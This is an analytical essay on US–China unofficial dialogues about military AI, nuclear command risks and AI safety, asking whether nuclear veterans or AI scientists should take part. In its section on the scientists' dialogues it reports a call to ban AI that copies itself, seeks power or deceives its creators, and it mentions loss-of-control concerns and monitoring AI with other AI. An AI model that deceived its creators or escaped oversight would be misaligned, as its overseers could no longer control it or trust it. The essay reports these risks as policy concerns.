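Suppose software misreads satellite data as a missile attack, and a president orders retaliation. The president has kept the human-control pledge, because a human made the decision, but the software's mistake has still started a nuclear war. People who have worked with nuclear forces are best placed to judge how likely this is, because it depends on which other sensors would check the warning, how long the president would have to decide, and whether the country's forces could survive if the president waited.

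They may also be able to use AI to raise subjects that China has refused to discuss. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) recommends that one government share its analysis of how particular military AI systems could lead to nuclear escalation, so that the other can comment on or correct its assumptions. China would not have to discuss how many warheads it has. Nuclear experts would have an obvious role in such an exchange.

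Grandview's December 2025 dialogue, which covered AI's effect on nuclear security, brought together people with this kind of experience. According to CUSEF, the Americans included Rose Gottemoeller, a former under secretary of state for arms control, and James Ellis, the former commander of US nuclear forces. The Chinese participants included Sun Xiangli of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, China's main nuclear weapons laboratory. CUSEF reports that participants generally agreed the two countries should keep talking about strategic security, but it reports no specific conclusion about AI.

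The Brookings teams included few nuclear veterans, but they worked through a scenario on nuclear use and, by the American account, agreed that humans should control the final decision. A group can evidently agree on a principle without many nuclear specialists, but it would need them to work out what the principle requires of a warning system or a chain of command.

Even then, secrecy would limit what they could say. A retired commander may know where a warning system is weak but be forbidden to tell a foreigner. Sun Chenghao doubts that the two countries will be open with each other about nuclear systems soon. Nuclear experts can explain what a false warning would do, but someone else has to explain why the software might produce one.

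This premise is the most convincing of the four, though it covers only part of the AI agenda. It is a good reason to invite nuclear experts to sessions on NC3, but it does not make them the right people to discuss AI-designed pathogens or attacks on power grids.

### What a community of experts can do

Some supporters of long-running talks also value the relationships the talks create. Scholars call a cross-border group of experts with shared knowledge and standards an "epistemic community". Its members can disagree about policy and still agree on what counts as evidence. Santoro writes that, in theory, such a community is valuable in itself because it can limit the damage when diplomacy breaks down.

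Xiao makes a similar case for AI. She told the webinar that the Chinese team had to build a community of experts because the field was so new. Its members meet among themselves between rounds to keep up with military AI, and even those who miss a round contribute. The centre has also started AI dialogues with think tanks in Europe and Southeast Asia, so the community is no longer only Chinese and American.

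Santoro doubts that such communities can do much, citing the epistemic community of American and Russian experts. It neither prevented nor limited the collapse of relations between the two countries, which Santoro dates to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The US–China nuclear experts never had as much official diplomacy to support, so there is little reason to expect more of them.

The Russian example shows that a community of experts cannot save a relationship when a leader decides to go to war. The experts may still have made a difference before then, though nobody can say how relations would have gone without them, and they might help to restart arms control later. The AI teams want to make it less likely that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, which is a more modest aim than preventing a political breakdown. Experts who understand the technology and know their counterparts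 might be able to help with that if officials consult them in time.

Santoro concludes that unofficial nuclear talks are most useful when they help start official ones, and that reviving the unofficial talks without that goal would be "almost pointless". Xiao and Edelman also value unofficial talks as a way for the two sides to understand each other better. By Santoro's standard, the five rounds of AI talks between May 2024 and May 2026 were worthwhile only if they helped the governments start talking again.

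## The view that old impasses come along

Long experience can also be a handicap, because people who spent years disagreeing about nuclear weapons may disagree in the same way about AI. The new talks could then stall where the old ones did. Several of the nuclear arguments appear in recent Chinese writing on military AI, sometimes in almost the same words.

An impasse also requires both sides to repeat themselves from one meeting to the next. For AI, most of the evidence comes from essays, speeches and government papers, which show what one side thinks but seldom how the other replied.

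### No-first-use

Qi Haotian, a Peking University scholar on the Chinese team in the Brookings dialogue, wrote the chapter on military AI in the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues. Qi argues that no-first-use and "mutual no-first-use" initiatives "are needed to further ensure stability" because AI may expose the weaker country's nuclear forces.

The proposal is much older than the reason Qi gives for it. China sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty on mutual no-first-use in January 1994, according to the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025). In July 2024, the Chinese government again called for such a treaty, or at least a political statement. In the white paper, it defends the idea as a way to reduce strategic risks and avoid arms races, without mentioning AI.

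The Chinese experts Jiang cites go further and believe the policy would help deal with the risks of AI and nuclear conflict "at their root". In their view, ordinary deterrence will keep working whatever AI does to the rest of warfare, as long as each country is sure it can retaliate.

A simpler command system and more time to decide would help. But Qi is concerned about a weaker country that doubts its missiles would survive. The stronger country's promise would reassure it only if it believed the promise. American delegates to the nuclear talks doubted that such promises would hold in an extreme crisis, and AI gives them no reason to change their minds.

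The promise also does little to prevent a launch prompted by a false alarm. If faulty software falsely shows incoming missiles, a country can fire back and believe it has kept its word. Waiting until a warhead lands would prevent that mistake. In the white paper, however, China lists early warning and rapid response among the nuclear capabilities it is improving, which suggests that it wants at least the option of firing sooner.

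The nuclear argument for no-first-use has carried over to AI, and the American objections to it still apply. It is unclear whether the two sides have argued about it in AI meetings, and the organisers of the Brookings dialogue have not reported such a dispute. Chinese officials also leave no-first-use out of the white paper's passage on military AI, so for now mainly experts connect it with AI.

### Transparency

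In the June 2026 report, Sun Chenghao of CISS discusses closer US–China cooperation on AI, particularly where it involves nuclear weapons. Sun considers the two countries' most important weapons too sensitive for openness and calls mutual transparency "difficult to achieve in the near term". Sun adds that problems of verification and a lack of trust in arms control make talks even harder. Unsurprisingly, China's nuclear secrecy extends to the software in its nuclear systems.

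The official statements contain a closer parallel. On nuclear weapons, the government argues in the white paper that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance" and calls its no-first-use policy the most practical measure of transparency. In other words, China offers to explain what it would do with its weapons but not to disclose how many it has. On military AI, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department promised in February 2026 that China would "maintain policy transparency", according to Geopolitechs. China could keep that promise without disclosing which AI systems it has or how well they work.

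Robert Rust, a China analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025) that the transparency some readers hoped for about China's nuclear arsenal and strategy "was never likely".

The Chinese case for secrecy is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. A small nuclear force may not survive if an enemy knows where it is. Knowing how a military tests its target-recognition software would not let an enemy destroy the software in a first strike, although details of its weaknesses could help the enemy fool it. Partial disclosure is therefore more feasible for AI, and some Chinese experts have begun to propose it. Qi suggests that the two countries might eventually share some of their testing practices and some safety information about their algorithms.

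Cai Cuihong, who studies AI governance at Fudan University, also conditionally favours exchanges. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises an essay she published in May 2026. She proposes that the two countries share safety incident reports, methods of evaluating models, and experience of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. But she says China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules for assessing risk that the United States wrote alone.

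Chinese nuclear delegates similarly feared that official talks would become a way to press China for disclosure. They wanted the stronger country to open up first. Cai instead asks for both countries to open up together, a condition American negotiators could meet.

### General principles and detailed practice

China's official statements on military AI consist largely of principles. In a paper for the United Nations, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), the government sets out five. Countries should:

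- act prudently and responsibly
- keep people responsible and weapons under human control
- use military AI for good and within international law
- govern it flexibly as the technology changes
- make the rules together, with the United Nations playing its due role

The paper's most practical suggestion is to test and manage AI systems according to their risk, but the ministry does not define the levels of risk or describe the tests. The position hardly changed over the next 14 months. Li Chijiang repeated the five principles in Spain the following February, and in June 2026 Shen Jian, the disarmament ambassador, again called for prudence, human control and a framework based on consensus, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

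Sun thinks the two countries should approach military questions by building on the principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". American veterans of the nuclear talks would recognise this preference, since Santoro found that Beijing wanted to settle the main issues before the practical arrangements.

Yet the same Chinese experts also make detailed proposals. Sun wants to examine nuclear systems step by step for the risks that AI introduces. Qi proposes a hotline modelled on the American–Soviet one and gives it a deliberately narrow job. During an incident, officials would use it to establish whether a dangerous malfunction was real, whether someone had faked it and whether it was spreading. They would not try to settle who was to blame. Qi even drafts the contents of the message:

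- when the incident happened
- which sector it affected
- how confident the sender is about who caused it
- any signs that someone faked it
- what the sender has done to contain it

Jiang would model the procedures for accidents involving unmanned equipment on those that the International Civil Aviation Organization uses to investigate air crashes.

Detailed arrangements can still fail for lack of political will. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, pointed out in the ChinaTalk newsletter in September 2026 that the two militaries already had an emergency phone line. The American defence secretary tried to use the line when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

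The Americans do not always push for more detail, either. The United States did not attend the UN's first meeting devoted to military AI and its effects on peace and security, held in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants considered measures ranging from information exchanges to a binding ban on AI in targeting.

China did not sign the declaration at the A Coruña summit. One of its objections, according to Geopolitechs' summary of an explanation by Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang, was that principles such as "responsible use" were too vague. Jin also thinks that both China and the United States found the text too general to deal with concrete dangers such as misjudgment on the battlefield. This is a journalist's interpretation, not an official statement, but if it is right, China rejected the declaration partly for being vague,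 which is also an American criticism of China's own proposals.

This disagreement is not an impasse by the strict definition. The Chinese participants in the Thailand series initially preferred broad principles, but seven months later Chinese experts were among those who agreed on 22 fairly specific testing practices. The official position has stayed general.

### Absolute security and absolute advantage

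Chinese officials have long accused the United States of wanting to be so secure that no other country could threaten it, which would leave it free to threaten everyone else. Missile defence is their main example. In the white paper, the government objects that "a certain country" (the United States) is building the Golden Dome missile shield "in pursuit of absolute security" and seeks "absolute strategic superiority".

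Chinese officials have used very similar language about AI for several years:

- In 2021 Li Song, then the arms control ambassador, opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", as the South China Morning Post reported.
- In its April 2025 paper for the UN, the foreign ministry asked all countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage through AI".
- In February 2026 Li Chijiang urged them to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage".
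- In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesperson, opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance", according to CGTN (2026).

This is the closest match in wording between the two fields, and the reasoning is also the same. China worries about any technology that would leave it unable to retaliate. AI that finds missiles before launch and defences that stop them in flight would both reduce the number of Chinese warheads that reach their targets, and together they would be worse for China than either alone.

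The demand is hard to negotiate over because no official text explains what would make an advantage "absolute", so neither side could show whether the United States had complied. The United States also openly aims to stay ahead. Qi writes that it is speeding up its use of military AI to preserve its advantages on future battlefields. Xi Jinping, for his part, has repeatedly called for China's armed forces to adopt AI faster and wants them to be "world-class" by mid-century.

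Qi is more even-handed than the officials. Qi argues that both countries "seek to use new technological possibilities to produce changes advantageous to themselves", and that neither is likely to make concessions on its own initiative. According to Jiang, Beijing takes a different view and blames the unilateral behaviour of particular countries, not the technology, for making the world less safe.

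A negotiator who starts from Beijing's view will see little point in discussing test procedures or warning systems until American intentions change. An American negotiator will see that as a refusal to discuss the problem. This seems to be the old dispute most likely to halt AI talks. But Chinese officials do not always raise it. The phrase does not appear in the white paper's passage on military AI or in Fudan's summary of Shen's June speech.

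### Strategic stability

The disagreement over what "strategic stability" means also extends to AI. Just before the presidents met in May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, where Liu Chong works, published an essay on how the two countries could coexist. According to the newsletter's summary, the institute names AI as an area where they need to build "constructive strategic stability". The essay covers economic opportunities as well as dangers, and also discusses biotechnology and quantum computing. The institute is using the term in the broad Chinese sense, which covers the relationship as a whole.

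Others start from the nuclear meaning of "strategic stability" and try to extend it. Xiao Qian recorded a podcast on the subject that summer. In the podcast's notes, *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), CISS observes that people have long associated the term with nuclear deterrence and asks how they should think about it now. Qi uses the term in something close to the American sense when discussing whether each side could still retaliate. Chinese usage is therefore no more uniform than it was in the later rounds of the nuclear dialogues, when some delegates had accepted the narrower meaning.

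The difference could cause trouble if the governments put "AI and strategic stability" on an agenda without defining the phrase. The Americans might come ready to discuss early-warning software, while the Chinese might want to begin with American export controls on computer chips. Kimmel expects the same problem with newer terms. When Xi called in July for AI that is "secure and controllable", he could have meant that AI should be safe for users or that China should not depend on foreigners for it.

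### How a dispute could move from one field to the other

These arguments could plausibly have carried over into the AI talks in two ways, the first being through people who took part in both. A Chinese expert who has argued for years that a small arsenal depends on secrecy may see a request for AI test results as another attempt to expose China's weaknesses. An American veteran of the same meetings, who has often objected that no-first-use can't be verified, may dismiss a Chinese pledge on AI for the same reason. Both would be acting in good faith, using the ideas they know best.

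The other route is through organisations. A think tank that relies on a ministry for commissions and access has good reason not to contradict it. In China, one department of the foreign ministry handles both nuclear arms control and AI, so the same officials can apply one set of phrases to both. Mokry, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, says Chinese arms control has become a "multidomain governance project".

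Hardly anyone has argued in print that nuclear experts bring old impasses into the AI talks. A Brookings commentary on urgent AI risks comes fairly close. It warns against treating the official talks as arms control negotiations and recommends regular contact between technical experts in government. But this advice is about what the talks should aim for, and the commentary does not accuse nuclear experts of bringing their quarrels with them. Kimmel is also sceptical of plans that treat AI as an arms control problem, but blames China's interests rather than the participants. The view described here is therefore largely reconstructed from scattered remarks.

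A small poll by Kimmel somewhat supports the idea that past experience shapes expectations. Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for official AI talks. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six worked on AI safety in Track II talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were less hopeful on nearly every topic. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks, one of which was using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software.

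The other was nuclear risk. This fits poorly with the impasse view, because the people with the most experience of failed official talks thought the oldest subject was one of the most promising. The poll is also too small to prove much. Kimmel found the participants through personal contacts and referrals, and the former officials had not necessarily worked on nuclear weapons. They may have been more pessimistic because they knew more about how official talks go.

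The Chinese evidence does not fit the explanation about people very well. Qi and Sun, who supply two of the clearest parallels, are not known to have taken part in the nuclear talks. Li Chijiang very probably did, since he appears to be the former secretary-general of CACDA. But when he warned against "absolute military advantage" in 2026, he was repeating a position that another ambassador had stated in 2021. Nuclear arguments are common knowledge among Chinese security scholars and diplomats, who can use them without having attended the talks.

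There is better evidence that organisations matter. At the A Coruña summit, Xiao Qian based her remarks on "China's principles and policy positions", according to CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026). At the UN meeting in June, she used official documents to explain Chinese terms for military AI. During the same visit, Ambassador Shen briefed her delegation on China's positions (CISS, 2026), and the delegation also met its partners from Brookings. The Americans could reasonably have wondered whether she was expressing her own views or the ambassador's.

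Although CISS and its experts speak from official positions in public, they can still contribute something more. In a report the centre published, Qi describes American rules on autonomous weapons as a form of restraint and finds the two countries' principles "not fundamentally at odds, in spirit". Chinese officials do not usually talk about American military policy that way.

### The reply that governments would disagree anyway

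One objection is that these positions belong to the two governments and would come up whoever attended. A country with fewer weapons wants to hide them and wants its rival to hold back, while a country that is ahead wants to see what the other has and keep its own options open. If China thinks it is behind in military AI as well as in nuclear weapons, it will probably take the same position on both, even if it sends software engineers instead of nuclear veterans.

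Kimmel makes this case most directly. China appears to be racing towards nuclear parity because it does not want to negotiate "from 'behind'", which Kimmel regards as the best nuclear parallel to the AI race. In Jin's similar account of the A Coruña summit, the United States feared that rules would end its lead, while China was catching up and wanted room to continue. Edelman, of the American team, said in the Brookings podcast that the main obstacle to the dialogue had always been the wider political relationship, which academic exchanges do not control.

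The UN meeting in June offers some independent support. Klare reports that participants could not agree on how to respond to the risks of military AI, and that Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to anything binding. Governments with large armed forces have their own reasons to dislike limits on a useful technology, and the US–China nuclear meetings cannot explain Russia's position.

If the balance of power explained everything, China would become more open as its nuclear forces grow, but Chinese delegates in Shanghai in 2024 refused to discuss their build-up. They may have been waiting until the gap with US forces was smaller, or secrecy may have become a habit. The balance of power also does not explain why Qi and Cai are willing to exchange information that Chinese officials have not offered. Governments appear to set the limits, but participants have some freedom within them.

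### The same Chinese experts with European partners

One way to separate these explanations is to look at what Chinese experts say about military AI when Americans are absent. CISS has held a dialogue on the subject with Europeans since 2024. It grew out of an October 2023 meeting at which CISS's partner, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, proposed military AI as a topic (CISS 2023). The European side has included scholars from Dutch universities, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Swedish Defence Research Agency (CISS 2024). Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and China wants them to adopt no-first-use too, but it has no nuclear dispute with any European partner comparable to the one with the United States.

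The Chinese side was largely the same in both dialogues, with Xiao Qian, Chen Qi, Sun Chenghao, Qi Haotian, Lu Chuanying, Li Qiang, Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling taking part in each. The fourth European round met in Munich on 12 February 2025, according to CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the twelfth American round began there the next day. If CISS carried the old disputes with it, they should have come up in the European talks as well.

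The organisers summarised the four rounds of 2024 and 2025 in a report that Tsinghua CISS published in April 2026. The table compares that report with the disputes described above.

| Dispute with the United States | In the summary of the China–Europe dialogue |
|---|---|
| No-first-use | Not mentioned |
| Transparency | A challenge, because AI decisions are hard to explain and countries regulate data and algorithms differently |
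| Principles or practice | Experts worked through scenarios and wanted to start with technical faults |
| Absolute security or advantage | Not mentioned |
| Strategic stability | AI may upset it; no reported dispute over its meaning |

Transparency was the only old dispute to return as a difficulty, and its meaning had changed. The experts worried that even the people who use an AI system cannot fully see how it reaches a decision. At the third round, held in Seoul in September 2024, they agreed that greater transparency would help prevent accidents and escalation, according to CISS (2024). Nobody is reported to have argued that the weaker side needs secrecy.

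The Chinese experts were also willing to discuss particular cases. In one scenario, software that advises commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a military one, and the countries involved have no standard procedure for contacting each other. In another, an AI weapon causes unintended harm on land, and the participants had to consider whether to hold its designers, its operators or their superiors responsible. The other challenges they identified were the speed of AI-assisted decisions and the growing role of private companies, and neither divided China and Europe.

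This result supports the reply, because the Chinese experts did not raise the Chinese complaints about American power when no Americans were present. It counts particularly against the idea that CISS repeats the ministry's phrases everywhere, since the ministry's warning about "absolute military advantage" is addressed to every country and could easily have gone into the summary.

The test provides much less evidence about nuclear veterans, because none of the five Chinese experts known to have joined both the Brookings dialogue and nuclear talks appears in the published accounts of the European rounds. Even if some had attended, they would have had little reason to raise missile defence with a Dutch law professor, and their old habits might return only when Americans are present.

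Both sides had to approve the summary, so either could have kept an embarrassing quarrel out of it. The organisers of the American dialogue publish equally tactful accounts, which do not present no-first-use or absolute security as disputes either. Those arguments come from essays and speeches that Chinese authors wrote on their own. Comparing those texts with a jointly approved summary may make the European talks look more harmonious than they were.

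Differences between the two language versions suggest some polishing. In the English version, the participants "identified a common set of risks". In the Chinese version, CISS's *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告* (2026), they only discussed the risks. Both versions acknowledge that Chinese and European experts had different priorities and views on some issues, but neither specifies which.

The European agenda has since moved in the same direction as the American one. The fifth European round, on 10 February 2026, covered non-state actors' misuse of advanced AI, according to CISS (2026). The American dialogue opened its fourteenth round in the same city the next day, with biological security among its subjects. The Europeans had no Track 1.5 series to inherit from, so developments in AI are a likelier reason for the shared agenda than the legacy of the nuclear talks.

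## The view that AI talks need different participants

A third view is that the unofficial talks should include people from the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and researchers at universities and non-profit organisations who study how those systems fail. Supporters of this view argue that diplomats, retired officers and arms control experts do not know enough about the technology. The US and Chinese governments owned every nuclear weapon they discussed and decided who could know how it worked, but they do not have this control over AI. Supporters can hold this view without thinking that nuclear veterans do any harm.

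### No state has a monopoly

Part of the case for different participants is that AI developers have knowledge that officials lack. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer, who works on AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls the leading developers "the world's foremost experts on the products they are building". He wants the two governments to compare ways of testing models for extreme risks. He thinks they should not reveal how they try to make a model give up sensitive data, or share the specialist biological knowledge that goes into some models. Officials would need the developers' help to judge what is safe to share. Officials' knowledge also soon goes out of date, because developers update models after release and users discover new abilities in them.

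Kimmel, the former diplomat who polled experts on possible topics for official talks, also thinks much of the key expertise lies outside government. One easy way to collect it would be to invite public comments on what the talks should cover, as Washington did in 2026 for a planned US–China Board of Trade.

The rest of the case is that governments have less direct control over AI than over nuclear weapons. A government that signs a nuclear agreement can order its own forces to obey it. To carry out an agreement on AI, it would also have to persuade or compel companies, including some that let anyone download their models.

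In the prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, adds that neither country can keep a lasting lead in AI. Li cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a model that matched the best Western ones at a fraction of the cost. But this point is separate from the question of who should take part in the talks, since governments still owned all the bombs after the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in 1949.

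Authority within governments is scattered too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least nine American agencies with a role in governing advanced AI. None is clearly in charge of testing models, deciding on their release or talking to China about the risks, and China has a similar problem.

Private groups can also examine the technology, which no independent organisation could do with a warhead. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, evaluates the safety of leading models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

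The argument is much weaker for military AI. Companies may supply the software, but armed forces decide how to use it in weapons and warning systems, and they keep those decisions secret. The lack of a state monopoly on AI is a good reason to bring new people into talks on engineered pathogens, cyber attacks and loss of control, but it does not make computer scientists authorities on NC3.

### The scientists' dialogues

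The best-known talks of this kind are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. A non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI labs.

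The series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes four meetings, and Li's essay mentions a fifth in London. At each of the four, the scientists agreed on a public statement:

| Meeting | What the scientists called for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human help, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber attacks |
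| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements and institutions for AI emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and more money for research on safety and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety testing, "red lines" that an international body would help to verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |

The nuclear talks worked differently. Panofsky's scientists issued no joint statements, and the Brookings teams published nothing for 14 months. A public statement gives officials something to cite, but people who must sign one are less free to try out doubtful ideas. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology, attended several Track II talks on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she says people could be more candid there partly because they did not have to reach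 a public consensus.

The website lists 47 people who signed at least one of the statements. Most are researchers at universities or institutes. Only five hold posts at AI companies. Four of these are at Chinese companies (two at Zhipu AI and one each at ByteDance and RealAI), and only one is at an American company, Anthropic, although the knowledge of American companies is central to Singer's argument.

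None of the 47 is known to have taken part in the US–China nuclear talks. The most familiar name is Fu Ying, the first head of CISS, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Both she and the Berggruen Institute link the scientists to the Brookings dialogue. The institute helps to fund that dialogue and worked with the Safe AI Forum on the Venice meeting. The website mostly gives people's current posts, not their full careers, and it marks Fu as the only Shanghai signatory, although Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and Russell were also there. A nuclear veteran could therefore have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of one.

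The scientists do have access to Chinese officials. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, they presented their red lines to senior officials and company heads, and the organisers said the officials were enthusiastic. They met senior officials again in Shanghai, at a meeting held alongside China's main annual AI conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists the Beijing Academy of AI as a partner in the 2024 meeting, so Chinese research institutes helped run the talks as well as sending delegates.

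### Concordia AI, Carnegie and a visit to China

Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel. It also convenes experts, mostly at public forums. Speakers at its Shanghai forum in July 2026 discussed freely downloadable models and AI that improves itself. The speakers included Bengio, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, all of whom have taken part in IDAIS.

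Another speaker was Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy and a former Indian ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He has an arms control background but no connection to the US–China nuclear talks.

Concordia AI has also written two papers with Carnegie, one on AI safety as a global public good and one on international scientific assessments of AI's risks. Singer convenes Track II dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, but Carnegie does not name the participants, so it is unclear whether nuclear veterans attend. Singer's project belongs to Carnegie's technology programme rather than its nuclear policy programme.

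Many of these people already know one another. China Focus traces a network of former staff and affiliates of GovAI, a research organisation that began at Oxford. The network includes the founder of Concordia AI and a co-founder of the Safe AI Forum. Others have gone to Carnegie, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. Li argues that such friendships would keep cooperation going even if one channel closed. Supporters of the nuclear talks made much the same claim about their own community, but the Track 1.5 series still ended.

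Three American AI policy specialists visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, as Kelly, Beall and Elmgren describe in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026). They spent six days arguing that AI systems might become too capable and autonomous for people to oversee or correct. They spoke at two conferences, including the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University, and met privately with researchers, officials and people from industry.

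Mark Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Karson Elmgren explained technical ways of monitoring AI systems, including using other AI to oversee them. Steven Kelly proposed a list of warning signs for loss of control, adapting a method that intelligence agencies have used for decades to spot crises before they start.

None of the three has a known nuclear background. Kelly is a retired FBI agent who handled cyber security and new technology at the White House. Beall was the first director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which Jack Shanahan led. Elmgren has worked at OpenAI and the RAND Corporation. With members like Kelly and Beall, a group can understand how the security services work without including anyone from arms control.

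The visitors came home convinced there was a basis for structured talks, but they may have chosen a hard subject. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) suggests that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to persuade the Chinese authorities, who worry more about controlling content. Proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks might do better. But the authorities may be changing their minds. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to both loss of control and biological risks.

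### What American and Chinese documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of which people should discuss which subjects. It compares 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and a few other bodies. The researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and picked out 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. For each subject, two of them separately judged whether the two countries' positions overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, then discussed any disagreements.

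They found strong overlap on two of the eight risks, unreliable systems and systems that give users too little information about how they work. Overlap was moderate on five risks, including bias, poor cyber security and dangerous capabilities such as helping to make weapons. It was weak only on privacy. The countries agreed less about what to do. Both favoured consulting a wide range of people and using AI to improve safety, but they had little in common on legal liability or on rules requiring developers to disclose information.

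Even when both countries name the same danger, they may think of it differently. The Biden administration asked how much an AI system would add to a person's ability to make a chemical or biological weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemical content, but classed it with illegal content such as gambling and pornography. Chinese and American teams could therefore both report testing for chemical risks but have measured different things.

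The recommendations of Siddiqui and colleagues divide the subjects among several kinds of talks:

| Who should talk | About what |
|---|---|
| Governments | Testing models for abilities that affect national security, and keeping advanced AI away from dangerous non-state groups |
| Standards bodies | The reliability and robustness of commercial products |
| Industry groups | Labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin |
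| Legal and policy experts | Registers of models, and rules that apply above a set amount of computing power |
| Scientists | Using AI to make AI safer |

This supports a modest version of the third view, that different subjects need different people. It cannot settle whether nuclear veterans should take part, because none of the eight risks concerns military use of AI.

The evidence is also dated. The team collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The team acknowledges this, and adds that a subject the two countries agree on is not necessarily the one most worth discussing. Saad Siddiqui, the lead author, works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice statement, so the recommendation of IDAIS as one of the venues is unsurprising.

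### What 13 people thought feasible

Kimmel polled seven former American officials and six Track II participants on 12 topics, including some of these. Kimmel took the topics partly from the study by Siddiqui and colleagues and partly from news coverage of the official AI dialogue that the presidents had announced in May 2026. The former officials had experience of talks with China under the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations.

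Each person rated every topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that a dialogue between the governments would make meaningful progress on the topic. Value meant how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

The Track II participants were more hopeful than the former officials and considered the topics more urgent. The former officials rated only nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software above 50 per cent for feasibility. Kimmel points out that the two governments had already reached an agreement on nuclear risk under Biden. The software work might benefit from a statement of principles, but it would need close cooperation.

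Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the danger that AI could help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- controls on AI models to prevent biological misuse
- risks from non-state groups
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Kimmel argues that experts can discuss the first three in technical terms and that the two governments' interests in them generally align. He suggests starting with a working group that shares information in ways that require little of either government, then moves to closer cooperation if that goes well.

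A poll of 13 people can show that some experienced people hold these opinions, but not how common the opinions are. One person could also have determined which topics ranked highest. If one of the seven former officials had rated a topic 5 instead of 1, the group's average for that topic would have risen by more than half a point.

Kimmel also relied on personal contacts and referrals, and people who know the same person may well think alike. The gap between the groups is more believable than the ranking because it appeared on nearly every topic, though one or two consistent pessimists could have produced much of it. Even if the gap is real, the former officials were not necessarily better judges, since years of failed talks may have made them too pessimistic about a new subject.

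Three of the four leading topics in the results require biologists, chemists and people who test AI models, while the fourth requires nuclear experts, whom the new dialogues mostly lack.

### Access to governments and armed forces

One reply to the third view is that scientists and AI companies have little access to the armed forces. Sarah Beran, the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, gave NPR an example of how such access can help. After China cut off military talks in August 2022, the administration floated ideas in Track II dialogues about the level at which talks should resume and what they should cover. It then negotiated through official channels, and the two presidents agreed to restart the talks in November 2023.

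Beran's account is unusually good evidence because she describes what the government did, although she is about to lead an organisation that runs Track II dialogues. Her account concerns military contacts in general, not AI, but a government that wanted to try out an idea about AI in warning systems would also need people on the other side who could take it to the armed forces. IDAIS participants met senior civilian officials and company heads, but there are no reports that they met Chinese officers. Shanahan's Track II work on military AI included retired officers, and he told NPR that it had helped to prepare the human-control pledge.

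Participants in the talks may also lack access in Washington. China Focus describes the people who join Track II talks on AI and the people who brief Congress on competition with China as largely separate professional groups. Private foundations concerned with AI safety fund much of the first group's work, while government contracts and donors with ties to the defence industry support the second. Li proposes that the government hire more people from the first group and invite its members to brief policymakers. Chinese researchers have more influence because they are closer to their government, but this also makes foreigners wonder whether their opinions are independent.

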